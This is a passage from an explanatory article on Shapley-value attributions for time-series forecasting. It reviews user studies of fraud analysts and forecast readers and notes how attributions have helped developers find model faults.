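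Kumar and colleagues reply that the average output may not correspond to any realistic case. A suitable reference helps, but each attribution still averages over many partial replacements, most of which nobody would consider making.

They also question the additivity property, which game theorists have called "mathematically convenient". In forecasting, however, additivity ensures that an input's attribution for a week's average forecast equals the average of its attributions for the seven days, as a planner would probably expect.

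The impossibility theorem concerns only changes near the actual input, whereas removing a feature often moves the input much further. In Turbé and colleagues' deletion tests, Shapley sampling beat a random ranking in all nine combinations of network and dataset. An attribution may therefore be a good guide to what happens if noise replaces the temperature readings, even if it is a poor guide to the effect of a two-degree change.

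### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Whether explanations help people is a separate question. The evidence closest to TimeSHAP's own use comes from Feedzai, the company that developed it. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fraud analysts to accept or decline online purchases that a deployed model was uncertain about. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation listing the six features with the largest attributions. The data were ordinary tables rather than event sequences, and the researchers chose the sample so that half the purchases were fraudulent.

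Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same three analysts in a more realistic setting. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts refer difficult cases to a senior colleague, and increased the sample to 500 transactions per condition. They also measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, because letting a fraud through costs more than blocking an honest customer.

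| What the analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: time | 2022: accuracy | 2022: time | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| Data, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

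In the first study, analysts became less accurate when they saw the score. SHAP seemed to recover most of that loss, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant, and it disappeared in the second study. There, SHAP made the analysts 16 seconds slower than the score alone did, without significantly changing their accuracy or the revenue lost. Explanations listing random features did about as well as SHAP.

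The analysts nevertheless rated the information as high quality in 64% of cases when they had SHAP, compared with 54% when they saw only the score. They rated the random and irrelevant explanations much lower, so they could tell that something was wrong with them, but this made no difference to their results.

Three analysts are too few to settle whether explanations help fraud teams in general. The order of the conditions could also account for part of the difference in speed, because the analysts saw SHAP before the random and irrelevant explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the end.

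### Readers of forecasts

Few studies have tested explanations of time series on people, and most of those tested something other than Shapley values. *TSFeatLIME* (2025), for example, explains forecasts with a simpler stand-in model. In its online study, the explanations were significantly more effective for participants without a computer science background.

Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, showed participants selected examples of a stock-forecasting model's behaviour instead of attributions. They report that their way of choosing examples helped participants understand the model's overall behaviour better than another leading method did.

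*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) tested how seeing a sales forecast split into its trend, weekly cycle, yearly cycle and events affected the way people adjusted it. Seeing the components reduced harmful adjustments, but letting people adjust each component separately led to the worst adjustments of all. Participants were most satisfied when they saw no components, so satisfaction was a poor measure of whether transparency helped.

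That is a reason to be cautious about surveys of experts. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports on heartbeats increased their trust in the model. The study didn't measure whether the reports improved their diagnoses.

Cardiovascular specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* also liked SHAP charts, often because the charts matched their clinical experience. One of them said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." If explanations convince experts by matching their expectations, experts will tend to trust a model most when its explanation confirms what they already believed.

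### Trusting the forecast

Attributions add up to the difference between the forecast and its reference value, whether the forecast is right or wrong. If a failed meter reports a load of zero, the attributions will correctly show that this reading lowered the forecast, but they will not show that the reading was faulty. Someone who knows the plant may spot the problem.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written explanations would help readers notice bad forecasts. A tree-based model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, and language models turned the model's SHAP values into short texts. Language models also replaced human readers, making 2,730 judgements in five experiments.

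In one experiment, the researchers corrupted the past readings by lowering them in cold seasons and raising them in warm ones. Readers who saw the SHAP values without text identified 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable, but those who also saw a text describing the values identified only 15%. The texts described the misleading attributions fluently and gave no sign of a problem. In another experiment, a text about the wrong week raised readers' confidence about as much as a text about the right one.

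These results are a warning about putting attributions into words, not about the attributions themselves, which the readers saw in both conditions. When the researchers tested SHAP values without text, accuracy at estimating the size of a forecast's error rose only from 36% to 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The readers were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both now old models, and people may behave differently.

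A user deciding whether to trust a forecast needs to know how accurate the model has been in similar conditions, whether it beats a simple baseline, and whether today's inputs are within their usual range. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) adds a measure of how predictable each series is, calculated by comparing its frequencies with those of pure noise. If a series barely differs from noise, neither the forecast nor its explanation deserves much confidence. Auditors have another reason to test the model itself, because its builder can design it to produce misleading explanations.

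### Faults that attributions have helped to find

Attributions have been most useful when someone checked them as leads. The attribution to clients' age in the fraud model prompted the audit that found more false alarms for older clients. In the calendar study, large errors had already revealed a problem with TiRex-2's holiday forecasts, and the attributions showed where to look for the cause.

Developers can also use attributions to improve a model's inputs, as *Explainability-Driven Feature Engineering for Mid-Term Electricity Load Forecasting in ERCOT’s SCENT Region* (2025) does for a load forecaster in Texas. They can test such a change by retraining the model and comparing its errors on later data with those of the original model. Dropping inputs with small attributions would be risky without that test. Chronos-2's covariates, for example, had small attributions, but its load forecasts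 were much less accurate without them.
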